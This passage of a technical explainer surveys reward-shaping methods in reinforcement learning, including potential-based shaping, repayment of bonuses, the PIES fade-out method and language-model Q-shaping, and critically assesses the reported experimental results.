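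Forbes and colleagues derive a condition that makes such a potential safe. For an episode of N steps, the expected value of γ^(N−t)Φ_N − Φ_t must not depend on the action the agent takes at time t. One way to meet the condition is to take back all the bonuses on the last step, by subtracting

(F_0 + γF_1 + … + γ^(N−1)F_{N−1}) / γ^(N−1).

Dividing by γ^(N−1) makes up for the discount on the last step. The discounted total of bonuses and repayment is then zero for every episode. In the corridor with a bonus of 0.5 for entering s1, the returns from s0 are:

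| Path | Original reward | With the bonus | With bonus and repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| One extra trip back to s0 | 0.73 | 1.63 | 0.73 |

The bonus makes the detour look better, and a later penalty cancels the bonus, restoring the original difference in return between the detour and the direct route. The bonus can still guide the agent early in training because a method such as Q-learning uses it immediately, while the effect of the penalty takes longer to reach the earlier states.

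The guarantee covers bonuses that don't depend on the agent's future actions. Klissarov and colleagues' reward for NetHack messages should be covered, since it shrinks the more often a message has already appeared. The guarantee also requires the episode to end no matter what the agent does. If the agent can walk back and forth forever, the task needs a time limit, because otherwise the agent never has to give back the bonuses it collected.

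In long episodes, the penalty that offsets an early bonus can be impractically large. At γ = 0.99, a bonus on the first step of a 200-step episode leads to a penalty 7.4 times its size on the last step. The agent also can't predict this penalty from its present state alone, because the amount depends on the bonuses it has collected. Forbes and colleagues tested their conversion in two small environments, a grid with a locked door and a walk along a cliff. They report that it kept the agent from settling on an inferior policy and could speed up training.

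### The dispute over arbitrary advice

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a conversion for any reward function in 2015, the dynamic potential-based advice whose error Behboudian and colleagues later found. The system learns H(s, a), the discounted sum of advice that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and uses −H as the potential. Once H has settled, it satisfies

H(s, a) = advice + γH(s', a'),

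so the shaping reward is H(s, a) − γH(s', a'), which is just the advice. If the advice is 0.5 for entering s1 in the corridor, the agent receives the same bonus that made it walk back and forth.

The potential-based form preserves the optimal policy only if the agent subtracts the current H when it chooses an action. The original method left this step out. Behboudian and colleagues tested the method with and without this correction in a four-cell grid, with an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal. The corrected version settled on the best route, but the original never did, even when the agent initially took half its actions at random.

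But when the adviser gave good advice, rewarding moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. This can happen because H changes during training. Suppose H for the recommended action was 0.2 when the agent last updated that action's Q-value, and is now 0.5. The Q-value contains 0.2 of extra reward, but the agent subtracts 0.5, so the action looks 0.3 worse than it is.

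### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues' own solution, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns ordinary Q-values from R and learns H separately from the advice. When it acts greedily, it chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + ξ · H(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero, after which the agent is an ordinary reinforcement learner. A larger C makes the advice last longer. With C = 100, for example, the advice has half its weight after 50 episodes and none after 100.

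Fading out a bonus inside the reward leaves old bonuses in the Q-values, which the agent then has to unlearn. PIES avoids this by keeping the advice separate from the Q-values, so every update of Q uses the true reward and the advice affects only which actions the agent tries.

In the four-cell grid, PIES found the best route despite the bad adviser. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without advice in a 20-by-20 grid and on a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The speed-up in the four-cell grid was small because an agent without advice solves it in a few episodes.

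The way Behboudian and colleagues chose C weakens these results. They tried several values and kept the best for each case, which was 5 for the bad adviser in the small grid and 50 for the good one. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose C this way. Forbes and colleagues also object that fading gives up the advice for part of the training, even if it is still useful.

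The guarantee holds only if the agent has enough time and exploration after ξ reaches zero to correct habits it picked up from the advice. PIES accepts any reward function, so a designer could use a program from Eureka or Text2Reward unchanged. However, Behboudian and colleagues tested only simple hand-written advice, such as rewarding moves to the right or down when the goal was in the bottom right corner.

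### Potentials and initial Q-values

Wiewiora proved in 2003 that shaping with a potential has the same effect on Q-learning as changing the initial Q-values. Suppose one agent trains with shaping and starts with all its Q-values at zero. A second agent trains without shaping, but its Q-values for every action in state s start at Φ(s). Given the same experience, the two agents' Q-values for each action in s always differ by exactly Φ(s).

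To see why, let Q' be the first agent's estimates and Q = Q' + Φ the second's. The gap between the shaped agent's target and its current estimate is

[R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + γ · max Q'(s', a') − Q'(s, a) = R + γ · max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a).

The potentials cancel, so both agents change their estimates by the same amount. They also rank the actions in each state the same way.

In the corridor, let Φ(s1) = 0.5 and let each update move an estimate halfway to its target. When the shaped agent steps from s0 to s1, it receives 0.45 and raises its estimate for going right from 0 to 0.225. The other agent receives no reward, but its estimates in s1 start at 0.5, so its target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and its estimate also rises to 0.225. When both agents then enter the goal, the shaped agent's estimate for that step rises from 0 to 0.25, and the other agent's rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

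A wrong potential is therefore like a wrong first guess, which experience can correct. Initial Q-values can also differ between actions in the same state, so the designer can use them to favour an action directly. But as Forbes and colleagues note, Devlin and Kudenko proved that initial values can't replace a changing potential. A neural network also has no separate entry for each state, so the designer has to train it towards the desired values, which may alter its estimates for other states.

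### Writing advice into the Q-values

Wu (2024), in *Enhancing Q-Learning with Large Language Model Heuristics*, guides the agent with Q-values from a language model. GPT-4 writes a program that returns a few examples, each with a state, an action and a Q-value. Good actions get positive values, and bad ones get zero or negative. The system then adjusts the Q-network to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and these values. After that, the agent trains on the environment's own reward with TD3, an algorithm that learns a Q-network and a policy network together.

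Wu compared this method, LLM-TD3, with ordinary TD3 and three other standard algorithms on eight tasks. The measure was the number of steps until an agent reached 80% of peak performance, averaged over ten runs. Some of the results, in thousands of steps, were:

| Task | Examples from GPT-4 | TD3 | Best of the other three | LLM-TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 4 | Failed | Failed | 140 |
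| Hopper | 2 | 474 | 634 | 269 |
| Ant | 2 | 444 | Over 1,000 | 389 |
| Humanoid | 2 | 664 | 444 | 594 |

LLM-TD3 was fastest on seven of the eight tasks, but on several by only a few per cent. Its gain over TD3 on Humanoid is surprising, since each state is described by 376 numbers and GPT-4 supplied only two examples. The largest benefit came in the mountain car task, where a car with a weak engine has to drive back and forth to get up a hill. The other algorithms all failed at this task.

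Wu also gave the agent wrong advice on a task where it had to swing up a pendulum, telling it to let the pendulum hang still. The agent recovered whether it got this advice at the start, during training or after it had learned the task. An agent with a non-potential shaping reward didn't recover. Potential-based shaping and PIES are also designed to cope with bad advice, but the test didn't include them.

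### The results of Q-shaping

*From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (Wu, 2024) extends the method to 20 environments: eight from standard control collections, nine from Meta-World and three with simulated drones. GPT-4o supplies the examples, which the system uses to adjust the Q-network and to move the policy network towards the good actions and away from the bad ones. A designer can therefore see the effect of the advice almost immediately and correct the advice without waiting for a full training run.

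The paper reports an average improvement of 16.87% over the best baseline in each environment, chosen from four standard learning algorithms (PPO, SAC, DDPG and TD3). Choosing the best baseline separately for each environment makes the test stricter, but none of the four received any advice. The result supports the claim that advice from GPT-4o helps. It doesn't show that adding the advice to Q-values works better than supplying it through a potential function.

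Part of the gain may come from selection. Q-shaping trains each of 20 agents for 5,000 steps before the advice and 10,000 after it, then drops the ten that do worse. The published average covers only the remaining ten, while each baseline's average covers all ten of its runs. In a test on four Meta-World tasks, selection alone reduced the number of steps by 4% to 41%.

Selection also uses extra training steps. Each dropped agent has used 15,000 steps, which adds 15,000 for each survivor. On the door-closing task, selection lowered the count from 30,000 steps to 25,000, but including the dropped agents would raise it to 40,000. The extra steps would matter less on the other three tasks. Advice clearly helped on all four, since TD3 without it failed to learn three of them within a million steps.

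The metric is also a weak measure of optimality. An agent counts as converged when it reaches 80% of the highest performance of any baseline, so it could reach that level quickly and then remain below the optimum.

The other headline figure, an improvement of 253.80% over reward design with language models, has a much narrower basis. It is the average over four Meta-World tasks:

| Task | Gain over the better of Eureka and Text2Reward |
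|---|---|
| Closing a door | 38.68% |
| Opening a drawer | 406.04% |
| Closing a window | 389.77% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 180.70% |

These percentages compare peak returns, not learning speed, so they can't be compared with the 16.87%. The comparison also put Eureka at a disadvantage. Wu limited it to one round of 16 candidates because each round takes so long, but Ma and colleagues had found that Eureka's rewards overtook the experts' only in later rounds.

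Measuring return favours Q-shaping, because it trains on the environment's own reward, while Eureka and Text2Reward replace it. An agent trained on a generated reward could open the drawer every time and still score poorly, for example because it moves in a way that earns less of the environment's reward. Wu acknowledges that generated rewards can raise success rates, but the headline figure doesn't measure success. The experiment is reasonable evidence that replacing the reward can lower the original return, but weak evidence that Q-shaping solves tasks more often.

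### What the proof covers

Q-shaping doesn't alter R, so the optimal policy of the MDP can't change. The method still needs a proof that the agent recovers from wrong Q-values. Wu's argument, which the first paper sets out in full, relies on errors shrinking as they do in value iteration. They shrink from any starting values, so the argument holds whatever the advice was.

The proof assumes discrete states and actions whose values fit in a table. It also assumes that the advice stops before the values converge. If the system kept adding the same advice to every update, the advice would act like a permanent bonus. The proof is about the MDP that the agent's data describe, which may lack important transitions.

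The corridor shows why this last condition matters. Suppose the model wrongly assigns −5 to going right in s0, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. It never tries going right, so its data contain no path to the goal. The Q-values can be correct for those data even though the agent walks into the wall forever. The agent has to keep exploring to recover from an estimate that is too low. An estimate that is too high is less dangerous, because the agent tries the action and finds out that it is bad.

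The experiments use neural networks and continuous states, which the proof doesn't cover. Updating a network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others, so the errors may not shrink in every round. Wu also gives an upper limit on the number of samples needed, but it grows with the square of the number of states, so it gives no limit when there are infinitely many. The recovery on the pendulum is encouraging evidence for networks, but it doesn't guarantee that they will always recover.

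Potential-based shaping can't guarantee that a network finds the best policy either, but its theorem guarantees that the task's optimal policies stay the same, whichever algorithm the designer uses.

### Bias or weak guidance

Wu argues for changing Q-values on the grounds that earlier reward design with language models either biases the original MDP or guides the agent too weakly in complex tasks. Bias is a real risk. Most generated rewards aren't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, and some do change it, such as the bonus for stepping forward that made an agent walk in circles. But changing the optimal policy doesn't always make the result worse. Eureka's replacement rewards, for instance, mostly matched or beat the experts' rewards in fitness.

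Wu argues that potentials guide weakly because they can't recommend an action or apply in terminal states. Wu is right about terminal states, but a potential over states can still favour an action through the state it leads to, which is how it guides the agent in the corridor. With potentials that keep the optimal policies unchanged, Zhang and colleagues' agents found two objects one after the other in large grids, and Müller and Kudenko's learned to use a simulated kitchen. So shaping can avoid both of the faults Wu describes. Neither study included a humanoid or a robot hand, though, so potentials from language models might still be too weak for those.

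### Choosing a method

A reward that changes the optimal policy can be a reasonable choice if the designer uses a search that tests it against a trusted fitness measure. It makes sense when nobody can write R as a usable training reward, or when a limited learner can't reach the optimum of R anyway. The designer also needs a simulator fast enough for many training runs, and someone has to monitor the agent's final behaviour.

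Such a check can show that one finished policy is acceptable, but not that the reward is. If the agent will keep learning after the check, or if someone will reuse the reward with a stronger algorithm, a method that leaves the optimum unchanged is worth the extra work.

| Situation | Suitable choice | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model can judge which states are promising | Potential | The formula includes γ, and final potentials are zero |
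| Better judgements become available during training | Changing potential | The program subtracts the value from the agent's arrival, or recomputes all stored rewards |
| The bonus depends on the agent's history | Repayment at the end | Every episode ends, and episodes aren't too long |
| The advice is an arbitrary reward program | Separate advice that fades out | Enough training remains after the advice ends |
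| The advice concerns particular actions, and the algorithm learns Q-values | Advice in the Q-values | The advice stops, and the agent continues to explore |
| R is unavailable or out of the learner's reach, but a trusted fitness measure exists | Biased reward selected by fitness | The policy passes tests with new seeds and longer training, and people accept its behaviour |
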